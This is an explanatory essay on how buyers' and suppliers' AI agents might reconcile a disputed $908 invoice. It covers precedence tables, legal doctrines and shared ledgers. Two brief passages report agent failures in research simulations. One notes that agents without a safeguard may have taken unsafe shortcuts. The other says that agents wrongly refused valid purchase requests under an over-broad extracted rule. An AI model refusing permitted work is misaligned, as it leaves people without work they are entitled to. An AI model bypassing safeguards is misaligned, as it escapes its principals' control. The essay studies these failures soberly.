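# Resolving conflicting records when two organizations' AI agents disagree

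## How two companies' records come to differ, and what agents now do about it

When one company buys goods from another, each keeps its own record of the sale. The supplier records what it shipped and what the buyer owes, while the buyer records what it ordered, what arrived and what it paid. These records often differ. A difference over the same fact is called a discrepancy, and reconciliation is the work of comparing the records and explaining or removing each discrepancy. Clerks have long done this by email and telephone. Companies now hand parts of it to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can read documents, query other systems and carry out some steps without a person. Each agent acts for one organization, called its principal. If the buyer and supplier both use agents, the two agents may have to deal with the same discrepancy, each starting from its own principal's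 records.

### The documents and the three-way match

A sale of this kind starts with a purchase order, in which the buyer states the products, quantities and prices it wants. OASIS's *Universal Business Language Version 2.5*, a standard for electronic trade documents, specifies who issues the documents that follow. The supplier's side sends a despatch advice listing what is on its way (retailers call it an advance shipping notice). Whoever takes delivery can reply with a receipt advice, which confirms the goods and can report shortages or damage. The buyer's own record of the delivery is the goods receipt. The supplier claims payment with an invoice and, if the invoice proves too high, issues a credit note to reduce the amount.

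Suppliers normally invoice when the goods leave, although they may wait for the receipt advice. An ordinary invoice is therefore the supplier's claim about what it sent, made before the buyer has counted the goods. The buyer can object to an invoice, but only the supplier can correct it, unless the two have agreed on self-billing, where the buyer writes the invoice in the supplier's name. Earlier versions of the OASIS standard gave buyers the debit note for reporting discrepancies, but hardly anyone used it that way. In version 2.5, the debit note has become a supplier's document for raising an invoice.

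Many buyers do a three-way match before paying, checking that the invoice agrees with the purchase order and the record of goods received. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the US government's audit office, describes how federal staff traditionally compared the three documents on the item's identity, the quantities ordered, received and billed, the quality, and the price per unit. Where necessary, staff adjusted the invoice to match what the agency had received and accepted. According to Penn State's *Goods Receipt*, the university currently releases payment only once the three documents match and the payment term has run.

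The match protects the buyer well against an inflated invoice. It is a weaker test of what happened, because the buyer wrote two of the three documents. If the buyer's warehouse miscounted or nobody entered a price change, a correct invoice will fail the match.

### A dispute over $908

Suppose a supplier invoices a buyer $12,000 for 1,000 units at $12.00 each. The buyer's warehouse counted 47 cartons of 20, or 940 units, and the order in the buyer's system shows a price of $11.80. SAP's *Postings at Goods Receipt and Invoice Receipt*, part of the manual for one of the most widely used business systems, gives the usual rule for valuing a delivery, which is to multiply the quantity received by the net order price. By that rule the buyer accepts $11,092, which is $908 less than the invoice. The difference in price accounts for $200 of the gap (20 cents on each of the 1,000 units invoiced),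 and the difference in quantity accounts for $708 (60 units at $11.80).

The carrier's receipt shows 50 cartons, which would be the full 1,000 units, but the person who signed it did not count them. The supplier also has an emailed price amendment that the buyer's system never recorded. Each company can therefore support its figure, but both figures could be wrong, because the number of cartons and the price are separate questions.

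| Units delivered | Price in force | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $12.00 | $12,000 |
| 1,000 | $11.80 | $11,800 |
| 940 | $12.00 | $11,280 |
| 940 | $11.80 | $11,092 |

Splitting the difference would give $11,546, which matches none of the four.

### Where discrepancies come from

Such gaps are common, at least in the one trade where researchers have examined both sides' records. Auburn University RFID Lab's *Project Zipper* compared data from eight brands and five retailers, mostly on clothing, from June 2017 to July 2018. Among brands that packed and shipped in the usual way, the shipping notice fully matched the retailer's barcode scans in only 31% of orders. The lab notes that the other 69% were not necessarily wrong shipments, since either party's count may be at fault. It also warns against generalizing from the sample, because the companies were volunteers and the sponsors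 included suppliers of radio-tagging equipment, which the study recommends. The data are also old. I would be wary of using 31% as an estimate for trade at large, but the study's findings on how the records are made are still useful.

One order in it resembles the $908 case. The brand and the retailer both recorded the same 17 cartons, but the retailer's barcode scan counted 56 fewer items than the brand's notice listed. A radio-tag reading taken as the goods left almost exactly matched the brand's figure, and the Auburn lab concluded that the retailer had very probably miscounted. Under the usual practice, the retailer would have claimed money back for goods it had. However, all the supporting evidence came from the brand's end, because the retailer's tag readers missed too many items to confirm either count.

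The lab also found that some brands wrote the shipping notice before packing and then used it as the packing list. They relied on staff to correct any badly packed carton, so the notice did not reflect mistakes that staff missed. Brands often deleted the barcode scans from packing within a day. A retailer's internal systems could also alter the notice after it arrived, leaving the two companies with different versions. Some retailers did not know how many of their systems could do this, or kept no record of when and why someone had altered the notice.

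OpenPeppol, the association that maintains the Peppol specifications for electronic procurement, lists standard codes that a buyer can use to report why it objects to an invoice, including incorrect prices, quantities, items, references and payment terms. The codes classify the apparent error but don't identify its cause. For example, a buyer might report "quantity incorrect" because of a short shipment, a lost carton, a miscount or a second truck that is still on the road.

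If the missing goods are on a later truck, waiting may be enough to resolve the mismatch. According to SAP's *Invoices for Purchase Orders*, staff can enter either the invoice or the goods receipt first, and the later entry clears the earlier one. SAP's *Posting Quantity Variances* explains that when the invoice covers more than the warehouse received, the software treats the rest as still to come. If nothing comes, the balance stays open until someone clears it by hand. Despatch dates, the carrier's tracking data and any record that the supplier split the order would show whether waiting makes sense. In the $908 case, a later truck is possible but unlikely, because there is a carrier's receipt for all 50 cartons.

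Resolving a true difference in quantity requires physical evidence, such as packing scans, carton weights, the carrier's receipt or, best of all, a recount. A recount is possible only until the warehouse opens the cartons and mixes the units with other stock.

When two companies' records show different prices, the evidence for the correct one is the order, any later change to it, the contract's price list, and proof of who agreed to what and when. A retrospective change can also make a price wrong that was right on the day of shipment, and OASIS provides for credit and debit notes in that case. The email in the $908 case may be such a change, or a proposal that no one with authority accepted.

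Sometimes the companies have the same text but interpret it differently. Penn State defines "Net 30" as 30 business days after the invoice date, which is about six weeks. A supplier that counts calendar days will list the same invoice as overdue well before the university considers it due. The contract's definitions or the companies' past dealings might resolve a difference of interpretation, but a recount or a search of the files will not. If the meaning is still disputed, somebody has to rule on it.

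Identity errors are mistakes about which order or product a record refers to, and a correct total can hide them. If a packer picks a medium shirt instead of a large, the carton has the right number of shirts but one medium too many and one large too few. Checking the product codes, the order line references and the goods themselves will usually resolve the error. Oracle's *UBL 2.1 Invoice Application Response Outbound*, which translates Oracle software's rejection messages into Peppol codes, classifies an invalid item or order number under incorrect references.

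Peppol has no specific code for duplicate invoices, and Oracle's software reports them as "other". Correcting an invoice can create a duplicate. OpenPeppol describes a buyer that rejects an invoice because it lacks an order number, then asks for a new invoice but not a credit note, leaving the supplier to decide what to do about the original. If the supplier leaves the original open, its books show two debts for one delivery. Comparing invoice numbers may miss the duplicate, because the replacement may have a new number. The delivery behind both invoices and the record of payments are better evidence.

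### Agents for one side, and agents for both

Before agents, automated systems could send one company's objection to another, but people had to settle the dispute. Peppol's Invoice Response lets a buyer's system mark an invoice as accepted, conditionally accepted, under query or rejected, and ask for a partial credit note. The message goes only from buyer to seller, and OpenPeppol excludes attachments and discussion of the response from its scope. A seller who disagrees must pursue the matter by other means. In the $908 case, the buyer could query the invoice this way, but the supplier could not use Invoice Response to send back the carrier's receipt or the email.

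Most of the agents now on sale help one company with its side of a dispute. SAP offers a Dispute Resolution Agent that compares invoices with contract terms, looks for errors, and suggests a next step, such as a credit note, to the company's accountant. On the buyer's side, the Finnish company Basware has a Supplier Agent for invoice disputes and payment queries. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that the agent automates messages to suppliers, summarizes calls, and records next steps. Each action must first pass what Basware calls autonomy gates, which apply the customer's business rules and risk limits.

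A third product serves suppliers whose customers have paid less than the invoice. The software gathers remittances, proofs of delivery, and data from retailers' portals and carriers' websites, then assesses whether the supplier should accept or challenge the deduction (Tarre, 2026, *Celonis & Valence launch AI deductions disputes tool*). The two vendors say it is meant to cut such disputes from weeks to days, but a fast recommendation to challenge the buyer's $908 deduction could still rest on a carton count that nobody made.

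It is uncertain how far companies have gone beyond trials. In a survey that Basware commissioned, 61% of 200 finance leaders said they had deployed agents primarily as an experiment. One obstacle is that companies still write most contracts and invoices for human judgment, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic B2B Is Here. Are Your Contracts and Invoices Ready?*, which also reports that 83% of companies have yet to fully automate the collection side of their accounts. Automation on one side can also shift work to the other. PYMNTS's *Buyers and Suppliers Want B2B Automation to Pay Off for Both Sides* (2026) reports that a company may lower its own costs while passing administrative expense to its trading partner. For example, a buyer's agent might send out queries in seconds to a supplier whose staff answer them by hand.

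Here, an agent-to-agent (A2A) exchange means one in which agents of different principals deal with each other directly. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes a simulation of up to 200 specialist agents that communicate through a protocol called A2A, but they all work for a single enterprise, so their exchanges do not meet this definition. Agents that work across company boundaries do not always handle disputes. Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* describes an October 2026 pilot in which agents pay buyer-approved invoices on suppliers' portals.

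Products in which a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent work on a dispute together are new. One vendor, Causa Prima, dates only from 2026. *Startup Causa Prima raises $20 million to tackle billing disputes* (Grigera Naón, 2026) quotes an investor in the company as saying that other automation "assumes the bottleneck sits inside one company". An investor has reason to stress the novelty, but the SAP, Basware and Celonis products fit the investor's description of other automation.

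There are four main views on how two such agents should resolve a conflict like the one over $908. The companies could agree beforehand which record governs each fact, so that the agents only have to apply the rule. They could keep one shared record, which would leave less to reconcile. They could let the agents settle the difference between themselves, or leave the decision to people and outside adjudicators. The views differ on whether an agent can find out which record is right from evidence as thin as an unchecked receipt and an unrecorded email, whether two agents might agree on a false record, when a person should take over, and what the companies must log so that an outsider can judge the dispute later.

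## Agree in advance which record governs

The first view is that the two companies should decide how to handle discrepancies before any arise. For each fact that could matter later, such as a quantity, price or delivery date, they name one authoritative record, which will settle any disagreement about that fact. They also set a deadline for objecting and a tolerance, which is the largest discrepancy they will accept without inquiry.

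On this view, a record has authority over a particular fact, and no company has authority in general. A buyer's warehouse staff are well placed to count cartons because the cartons arrive there, but they have no special knowledge of the price, which depends on what both sides agreed. A rule that the buyer's system always prevails would let the buyer decide the price as well as the count.

Before a delivery goes wrong, neither company knows whom a mistake will favor, so both have some reason to choose the record most likely to be accurate. Once $908 is in dispute, each prefers whichever record helps it. Advance rules also suit software because two agents that apply the same rule to the same documents should reach the same figure. A more persuasive agent has no advantage, and an accountant can check the result by repeating the calculation.

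The companies always know something in advance, though. A buyer knows that its own staff will write the goods receipt, and those staff have little reason to count carefully if nobody can challenge their count. Merchants and judges faced this problem long before AI agents existed. They have usually let the other side challenge an authoritative record, but only on limited grounds or for a limited time.

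### How law and trade already rank records

A bill of lading is the receipt a sea carrier issues for cargo. The Hague-Visby Rules, an international code the UK enacted in the *Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1971*, set out how far anyone can rely on it. If the shipper asks, the carrier must issue a bill that states the number of packages, the quantity or the weight, using the shipper's written figure. The carrier may leave out a figure it has good reason to doubt or had no reasonable way to check.

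Between the shipper and the carrier, the bill is prima facie evidence of what the carrier received, so it stands unless the carrier proves otherwise. Once the shipper has transferred the bill to a third party acting in good faith, the bill becomes conclusive and the carrier can no longer dispute it. This protects the third party, which may have paid for the cargo without a chance to see it loaded. The shipper guarantees its figures and must compensate the carrier for any loss caused by errors in them.

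At the end of the voyage, the receiver must give written notice of a loss when it collects the goods, or within three days if the loss is not apparent. Otherwise the collection is prima facie evidence that the carrier delivered what the bill describes. The receiver then has one year to sue, unless the parties agree to extend it. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Fimbank Plc v KCH Shipping Co Ltd*, companies commonly write these rules into their contracts even where no law requires it.

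Ghana's version, which GhaLII publishes, shows that a record can be authoritative for some facts and not others. In some bulk trades, a third party customarily establishes the weight. If the bill of lading states that a third party did so, it is not even prima facie evidence of the weight against the carrier. This exception does not affect the other details in the bill.

None of this governs the $908 case directly, because the cartons did not travel by sea. But the reasoning about unchecked figures applies to the carrier's receipt, so the receipt would be a poor choice of conclusive record.

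Companies can also make a record conclusive by contract, but such a clause is harder to draft than it looks. In *Septo Trading Inc. v Tintrade Ltd* (Males, 2021), the English Court of Appeal ruled on a sale of fuel oil whose quality an independent inspector had certified at the load port. The parties' confirming email made the certificate binding except for fraud or manifest error. It also incorporated BP's standard terms "where not in conflict with the above", and those terms made the certificate binding only "for invoicing purposes". The law firm TLT reports that the oil was found to be off-specification after its transfer to other vessels.

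The trial judge read the standard terms as qualifying the email and found for the buyer, according to 7KBW's *Septo Trading Inc v Tintrade Limited* (2020), a note from the barristers' chambers that represented the buyer. The Court of Appeal held that the clauses conflicted, so the email prevailed and the buyer had no claim, as 7KBW later reported. Both courts considered the same oil and certificate, and the parties had agreed which document would prevail in a conflict, but the judges disagreed about whether there was one. Two agents reading the same contract could also disagree about whether its terms conflict.

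A company can also lose a dispute by staying silent. Under the American doctrine of account stated, a court may infer that a debtor agreed to a balance if it kept the bill for an unreasonably long time without objecting. In May 1866, a creditor in Chicago mailed an account to debtors in Indiana, who wrote back about twelve days later disputing only some of the items. The US Supreme Court held in *Wiggins v. Burkham* (1870) that the debtors, by not objecting to the other items, had admitted they were correct. They could still challenge those items, but they had to prove fraud, omission or mistake. They could also explain their silence, for example by illness or absence.

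The doctrine still decides ordinary trade disputes. In the New York Appellate Division's *Bay Ridge Lumber Co., Inc. v. Summit Renovation Corp* (2000), a building contractor had to pay $48,053 for materials because the supplier had signed receipts and the contractor had kept the invoices without objecting in time. New York Appellate Digest (2018) describes a case in which silence established the balance owed even without an enforceable contract. The claimant had bought about $1.9 million of solar cells during negotiations that failed, and sent periodic invoices for the cells and their storage. So a buyer whose agent leaves disputed invoices in a queue could be conceding them.

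The closest precedent for the $908 case is *Standard Oil v. Van Etten* (1882), a dispute over pieces of wood for barrel heads. The contract made the count by the buyer's inspector in Cleveland final. The seller's side counted 2,691,660 single pieces as it loaded the railroad cars, and the inspector counted 2,296,160. The seller accepted payment on the inspector's figures and raised no objection for over four months, then claimed another $10,532. Matthews, writing for the US Supreme Court, treated the inspector's count as binding unless there had been fraud or a mistake of fact, but allowed the seller to use its own count to prove such a mistake. If the seller proved one, the account it had accepted would no longer be binding either, because that account was based on the faulty count.

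The jury awarded $7,688, which matched neither side's figures, and Matthews accepted that the jury had allowed for possible errors in both counts. He also noted that ownership had passed to Standard Oil at the seller's end of the railroad, so the buyer would have borne any loss on the way. Because "quantity" could mean the number of cartons that left the supplier or the number that reached the buyer, a contract with a precedence rule has to say which one the buyer pays for.

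### A precedence table for the $908

Suppose the two companies had agreed on the table below and defined quantity as the amount that reaches the buyer's warehouse. If a discrepancy is within the tolerance, the supplier's figure stands.

| Fact | Governing record | Tolerance | Deadline for objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Buyer's goods receipt | 10 units | Buyer reports a shortage within three working days of delivery; supplier may demand a recount within two working days of the report, and the cartons stay sealed until then |
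| Price | Latest version of the order that both companies have confirmed | 5 cents a unit | Buyer objects within ten working days of the invoice |
| Delivery date | Buyer's goods receipt | One working day | Supplier objects within two working days of hearing the date |

In the example, the carrier's receipt is dated Monday, but the warehouse did not enter the goods until Wednesday. On Friday the buyer's agent reported the shortage and objected to the price.

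The agents start with the delivery date, because the other deadlines depend on it. The two records differ by two days, which exceeds the tolerance, so the goods receipt governs and the agents treat Wednesday as the delivery date. If the supplier does not object, the buyer has until the following Monday to report a shortage, so a report on Friday is in time.

On quantity, the shortage of 60 units is well over the tolerance, so the buyer's count of 940 governs for now. It becomes final unless the supplier's agent demands a recount by Tuesday. The carrier's receipt cannot replace the buyer's count under this table, but it is a good reason to ask for a recount.

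On price, the supplier has an email but no confirmation from the buyer, so the order at $11.80 is still the latest agreed version. The 20-cent difference exceeds the tolerance. The buyer owes 940 times $11.80, or $11,092, and the supplier issues a credit note for $908.

If only the third row changed, so that the carrier's receipt governed the delivery date, delivery would be dated Monday, the buyer's time to report a shortage would have run out on Thursday, and Friday's report would be late. The invoiced quantity would stand and the buyer would owe $11,800, even though nobody had learned anything new about the cartons. If the price row also let the supplier's latest written notice govern unless the buyer objected within five days, and nobody had answered the email, the buyer would owe the full $12,000. The companies might negotiate hard over the quantity row and hardly look at the date row,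 even though the date row changes the amount owed by $708 in this example.

Whether a tolerance applies per unit or per invoice can matter as much as its size. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that accepts price deviations below EUR 250 from preferred suppliers. If the limit here were $250 per invoice instead of 5 cents a unit, the $188 price difference on 940 units would pass without inquiry, and the buyer would owe $11,280. A supplier that learned of the limit could also overcharge by slightly less than that on every invoice, so the companies would need to track the total over time.

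### Holding both agents to the same version

A precedence table works only if both agents use the same versions of the table and the order it refers to. The price dispute in the $908 case arises because one company has an amendment that the other never recorded. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, propose software that keeps the terms in numbered versions that nobody can overwrite. Each version lists separate commitments, stating who owes what to whom, by when, on what condition and with what proof.

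To adopt a version, each company concerned must confirm its exact text. The software identifies that text by a hash, a short code computed from the content. If anyone changes the text, the earlier confirmations lapse. A chat message of "accept" is not consent on its own, and neither is silence or a missed deadline. Under these rules, the emailed price of $12.00 would have remained a proposal until the buyer confirmed it. But the rule covers new terms, and if a company ignored its bills, a court could probably still find an account stated.

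The software also keeps a ledger of outstanding obligations, including conditional ones such as a duty to pay after accepting the goods. Anyone who proposes an amendment must deal with every obligation in the ledger. They can carry it forward unchanged, or record that the debtor has met it, breached it or has a valid excuse, or that the creditor has waived it. The software checks every obligation, even those the proposal leaves out. The new version and all these decisions take effect together as one atomic change. If any part fails, the old version stays in force.

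Wang and colleagues describe a simulated order for 75 units in which the first 20 arrived late and a road closure blocked the rest. The amendment recorded that the buyer waived the lateness and counted the 20 units toward the total, leaving 55 to deliver by another route. In the $908 case, confirming a price change would have required replacing the old duty to pay with a new one, which would have made clear whether the higher price applied to goods already on order.

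To test the safeguards, Wang and colleagues had agents built on a Qwen language model run simulated deals, each once with the full system and once with a safeguard removed. The clearest result came from the safeguard that takes the list of obligations from the ledger instead of the agent's proposal. In 50 challenge cases, where an amendment could omit an obligation that was still outstanding, the agents reached the correct final state in 37 (74%) with the safeguard and 16 (32%) without it. In 50 ordinary cases, they reached it in 30 with or without the safeguard.

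It is less clear how the safeguard helped. In 24 of the challenge cases, agents succeeded only with the safeguard. In 17 of those, the unguarded agents had already gone wrong before the final checks, by getting stuck in loops or stopping early. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the feedback the safeguard gave the agents as they worked.

A second safeguard, which keeps conditional obligations on the list, had the opposite result. In its 50 challenge cases, the agents got 1 right with the safeguard and 10 right without it. Wang and colleagues could not explain this because their records lacked the details of each action. The safeguard may have blocked legitimate progress, or the agents without it may have taken unsafe shortcuts.

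A follow-up with fuller records was inconclusive. All 40 runs on the second safeguard failed because the agents asked the buyer to confirm a freight charge that they had listed in most of their own proposals as owed to the logistics company, and they could not correct the request in the simulation. The follow-up also did not reproduce the 74% to 32% gap. The agents got 9 of 10 challenge cases right both with and without the first safeguard, although that sample is too small to overturn the main result.

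Atomic amendment has no comparable support, because the agents failed all 50 of its challenge cases in both conditions. The complete system also did not beat an alternative that Wang and colleagues assembled from separate modules; the two got 53 and 54 of 477 cases right. I take one fairly narrow rule from this, which is to check any proposed change against everything still owed. Companies could easily add this check to the software they already have.

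### When the table gives no answer

No table covers every case, so the companies can also agree on a procedure for handling gaps. Suppose the driver in the $908 case had taken back three crushed cartons, and the two companies disagreed about who was at fault for the damage. The quantity row would give 940 units but would not determine who pays for the other 60. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a protocol for agents of different principals that turns a conflict into a structured record with an identity, a category, a severity and a list of the parties involved. Each agent marks the conflict as seen, accepted or disputed. At first, only the owners of the disputed matter or a designated arbiter may resolve it. After escalation, only the person or agent the parties escalated it to, or an arbiter, may do so. If nobody decides in time, the protocol freezes the matter and blocks further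 changes to it.

In the case of the crushed cartons, the agents would then know that the table didn't cover their dispute and who could decide it. However, Qian and colleagues tried the protocol on tasks such as editing code and planning a family trip, not on invoices. They also assume that the coordinator, the program that orders the messages and enforces the rules, behaves honestly, so the two companies would have to agree on who runs it. A freeze also favors the buyer in a payment dispute, because the buyer still has the money. The companies could reduce that advantage by having the buyer pay the undisputed $11,092 at once and freezing only the remaining $908.

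Sometimes nobody made the record listed in the table. The simplest remedy is to name a second record and say who loses if that one is missing too. Courts use the burden of proof for the second step. The jury in the barrel case was told to find for the buyer, apart from a small sum the buyer admitted owing, if it could not tell who was responsible for a mistake. New York Appellate Digest reports that a claimant relying on an account stated must show that it sent the invoices and that the other side received and kept them. The fallback should not reward the company that failed to make the record. If a missing goods receipt meant the buyer paid nothing, the buyer would have a reason not to count the goods.

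Unwritten policy is a harder problem. Kirchdorfer and colleagues of SAP Signavio imagine an agent matching invoices at a company whose rules are scattered. One procedure allows the EUR 250 tolerance, but another policy sends every discrepancy on medical equipment to compliance staff, whatever the amount. A local note explains who is responsible at one subsidiary. Some of the practice exists only in how experienced staff have repeatedly resolved the same mismatch. An agent with only the written tolerance could approve an invoice that those staff would stop.

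One proposal is a shared "organizational memory" that breaks the company's documents into individual rules, each with its source, its purpose and the conditions under which it applies. Software flags duplicates and contradictions, and a person approves each change. Repeated corrections by staff can become proposed rules.

They tested the memory on purchase requests, not invoices, using ten scenarios and eleven rules in made-up company documents. Agents without access to the policies acted correctly 30% of the time. A standard document search raised that to 70% or 80%, depending on the model, and the memory raised it to 88% or 95%. The search missed rules that apply to everything, such as a requirement to give a cost center, because those rules did not resemble the request. Most of the memory's errors were refusals of valid requests, which the researchers traced to a rule the software had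 extracted too broadly.

The test is small and the models are no longer new. More importantly, the documents contained every rule the agents needed, so the test did not cover unwritten practice. If such a memory shows that the buyer's staff usually accept small price differences, the buyer's agent can use it to decide what to concede. The agent should not use it to decide which record governs, because the supplier never agreed to that practice and cannot see it.

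The most serious objection is that the stronger company may write the table. A large retailer could make its own goods receipt conclusive on quantity and allow suppliers one day to object. The UK Supreme Court (2023) considered a similar clause in a shop lease, which made the landlord's certificate of the service charge "conclusive" unless there was fraud or a "manifest or mathematical error". By four to one, the judges held that the tenant had to pay the certified sum but could argue afterwards that it did not owe the money (Rowan, 2023, *An Inconclusive Account*).

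This "pay now, argue later" reading protects the weaker party without delaying payment, and companies could write it into a precedence table. But according to Stephenson Harwood's *When conclusive isn't quite conclusive*, neither party had proposed it, and lower courts had read the clause differently in three decisions. Lord Briggs dissented, objecting that a court should not be "mending the parties' bargain". Companies that adopt precedence rules to make disputes predictable may not want a judge to rewrite those rules.

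Legislators can also void some terms even when both sides agree to them. The Hague-Visby Rules, for example, void any clause that relieves a sea carrier of liability for its own negligence. Neither kind of protection helps a supplier much when it has lost $908, because a lawsuit would cost more. A small supplier would do better to bargain over which record the table names. It could ask for a joint count on arrival, which the Hague-Visby Rules accept in place of written notice of a loss, or for a count by a carrier that has agreed to check the cartons before signing.

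## Keep one shared record

A joint count on arrival would give the buyer and the supplier one figure for the cartons. Some people would go further and have the two companies keep a single record of the whole sale. In their view, companies have to reconcile because they keep duplicate records, and a precedence rule selects one copy after the two have diverged. If both companies wrote to one record, or accepted one kept by somebody else, they would have nothing to reconcile. Lacity and Van Hoek (2021) make this argument about freight in *Requiem for reconciliations*, blaming invoice disputes largely on trading partners' inability to see each other's data.

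The case for a shared record is strongest in the price half of the $908 dispute. Both agents would see the same order, the same proposed amendment, and the buyer's acceptance if there was one, instead of relying on an email that only the supplier has on file. A shared record would also prevent a retailer's systems from altering the retailer's copy of a shipping notice, a problem that the Auburn lab found.

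### A receipt with three signatures

In ordinary double-entry bookkeeping, a company enters each transaction twice in its own books. A buyer that receives $11,092 of goods adds that amount to its stock and to its debts, and if the totals don't balance, it knows it has made a mistake. The check works only within one company, so the buyer's books can balance at $11,092 while the supplier's balance at $12,000 for the same goods.

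In *Triple Entry Accounting*, Grigg (2005) proposed adding a digitally signed receipt that both parties and an intermediary hold. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone can check it, and the check fails if someone has changed the text. Grigg's blog, Financial Cryptography (2011), gives the example of Alice signing an instruction to pay Bob. Ivan, who issues the money, packages the instruction into a receipt, which becomes the transaction, and all three keep a copy. Grigg's summary of the paper's updated version (2024) describes this as turning "the opinions of firm owners into facts agreed between firms".

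The claim is convincing for digital cash, which Grigg designed the method for. A payment in such a system is just an entry that Ivan accepts, so the receipt can hardly be wrong about whether the payment took place. But whether a delivery of cartons arrives doesn't depend on what anyone signs. If nobody counted the cartons, a receipt with three signatures is no better evidence of the quantity than a receipt with one.

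Haruko's *Is Bitcoin really triple-entry accounting* explains that both parties to a draft invoice must sign because each gives something up, whereas a payment unconnected to a delivery needs only the payer's consent. In the $908 case, a buyer that doubted the count could refuse to sign. The companies would then have no shared record of the delivery and would argue about the signature instead of the invoice.

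The choice of third party matters too. Financial Cryptography (2014) discusses a simple version in which Alice and Bob check their copies against the books of an intermediary, Chuck. This fails if Chuck colludes with either of them. Signatures reduce the danger, since Chuck cannot sign for Alice, but he could still withhold a receipt. The carrier, the obvious third party in the $908 case, is a poor choice because it might have to pay for the three cartons if they disappeared from the truck, which gives it a reason to sign for 50.

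### Walmart Canada's freight ledger

Trading partners can also run a permissioned ledger, a shared database that only admitted members can read or add to. Each member can check that nobody has altered earlier entries. The best-documented example handles the bills that trucking companies send to Walmart Canada. Trucknews' *Walmart Canada leverages blockchain to solve a billing nightmare* reports that about 60 carriers moved nearly 500,000 loads a year for the retailer. Each bill combined fixed charges with extras such as waiting time, and almost 200 pieces of data could affect the total. LF Decentralized Trust's *DLT Labs™ & Walmart Canada Transform Freight Invoice Management with Hyperledger Fabric* relies mainly on the co-founder of DLT Labs, the Toronto company that built the ledger. It reports that reconciliation under the old system often ended when "one side or the other capitulated".

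The system, DL Freight, collects data about each load from both companies and from tracking devices on the truck. Programs on the ledger then apply the rates in the carrier's contract. For example, GPS data showing that a truck has crossed a set boundary can trigger a charge for waiting. The two companies create the invoice jointly this way, and Walmart pays it without further matching. Each carrier has a channel with Walmart that the other carriers cannot read.

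Lacity and Van Hoek report that disputes fell from 70% of invoices to less than 2%. FreightWaves gives a similar result for more than 150,000 invoices processed by the end of August 2020, and LF Decentralized Trust puts the later rate at about 1.5%. RILA's *Using Block Chain to Solve Supply Chain Challenges*, which advertises a talk by two Walmart Canada managers to a retail trade group, puts it at less than 1%. Walmart Canada and DLT Labs (2020) announced a 97% reduction, which matches a fall from 70% to 2%. All these figures appear to come from the two companies that built the system. Lacity and Van Hoek are academics, but Walmart sits on the board of the research center that published their paper.

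The starting figure is less certain than the later one. According to Trucknews, Walmart disputed almost 70% of invoices during peak periods, so the average over the year may have been lower and the improvement smaller. But *Walmart Canada Transportation Blockchain Payment System*, which the two managers published later (Lalonde and Ritter, 2022), gives a worse starting figure for a different measure. It reports that only 16% of carriers' invoices used to match Walmart's orders, compared with 98% afterwards. Both starting figures could be right, because a mismatch does not always become a dispute.

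Bison Transport was the first carrier to use the system. Its vice-president of finance, Rod Hendrickson, told Trucknews that a check on one recent day found a single disputed transaction. Bison had previously faced hundreds or even thousands of disputes at a time. The change in its accounts was so large that an auditor asked whether Walmart was sending it less freight.

Disputes seem to have fallen a great deal, but it is unclear how much of that was due to the ledger, because Walmart changed several other things at once. Lalonde and Ritter list rules agreed beforehand with the carriers, tracking data to confirm pickups and deliveries, and payment through Walmart's own treasury instead of an outside processor. An ordinary database could have used the same rules and data. Walmart also hosts the ledger, so in practice the carriers depend on a system run by their customer. All 65 carriers moved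 to the ledger, so there was no comparison group that had the new rules and tracking without it. DLT Labs's co-founder says the result would have been impossible without blockchain, but the company was selling one.

What counted as a dispute may also have changed. Carriers used to write invoices, which Walmart then compared with its orders. Now the companies create each invoice together, so they may settle a disagreement as a query before there is an invoice to dispute.

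A shared record also needs an operator that stays in business. In *Srivastava v. DLT Global Inc* (Ontario Superior Court of Justice, 2023), the same co-founder, by then dismissed, tried to have the ledger's developer wound up. Walmart was paying the company roughly $90,000 to $100,000 a month, while the company had told prospective investors that it was using up $1.8 million a month. The judge refused to wind it up because it had recently raised $17 million, but could not determine how long it could keep raising money. A customer in Walmart's position would want a usable copy of the records and the right to keep running the software.

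### Getting everyone to join

TradeLens was a much larger attempt at a shared record, but it closed. IBM and a division of the shipping company Maersk announced it in 2018 as a common platform for container shipping. It let shippers, carriers, ports and customs authorities exchange documents and information about shipments. According to ABI Research, five of the six largest container carriers had joined by mid-2019, and members together handled over half the world's container volume.

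Maersk (2022) announced in November 2022 that the TradeLens platform would go offline by the end of March 2023. The company said that the software was viable but that TradeLens had not achieved "full global industry collaboration" and so could not meet its financial targets as an independent business.

Walmart had an easier task than TradeLens because it pays every carrier on its ledger, and carriers that join get their money sooner. TradeLens had to attract Maersk's competitors to a platform that Maersk had helped create. That must have made recruitment harder, though Maersk's announcement does not give it as the reason for the failure.

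A ledger built around one large buyer might save that buyer work, but it doesn't solve the problem for suppliers and might give them more to do. If the supplier in the $908 case sells to 200 companies and each has its own ledger, the supplier has to connect to 200 ledgers and reconcile them all with its own accounts.

### Registering the invoice with a tax authority

Governments can get companies to join a shared record by making registration a condition of tax treatment, as India does with its Goods and Services Tax (GST). A supplier charges tax on its invoice, and the buyer can deduct that amount, called input tax credit, from the tax it owes. The authorities therefore want both companies to report the same invoice.

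Since the October 2024 tax period, India's Invoice Management System has let buyers respond on the government's portal to each invoice a supplier uploads (GST Council, 2026). Deloitte's *GSTN Advisory on the Invoice Management System (IMS)* (2024) describes the system as optional at launch and meant to reduce errors in credit claims and the number of official notices about mismatches.

According to TaxGuru, an invoice appears on the buyer's dashboard once the supplier records it, and the buyer can accept it, reject it or mark it as pending. On the 14th of the following month, the system drafts a statement of the buyer's credit from the supplier's filings and the buyer's choices. If the buyer has done nothing, the system treats the invoice as accepted.

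Buyers can leave some records pending only for a limited time. According to *FAQs on New Changes in IMS from October 2025 Tax Period*, for example, a business that files quarterly may hold a record for one further quarter. It must then accept or reject the record, and if it does neither, the record is again treated as accepted. If a buyer rejects a credit note, the supplier may have to add back tax that it had deducted. Verma (2026), in *Separate Tab for Rejected Credit Notes Provided in Outward Invoice Management System*, reports that since February 2026 suppliers have had a separate list of rejected records to help them find such cases.

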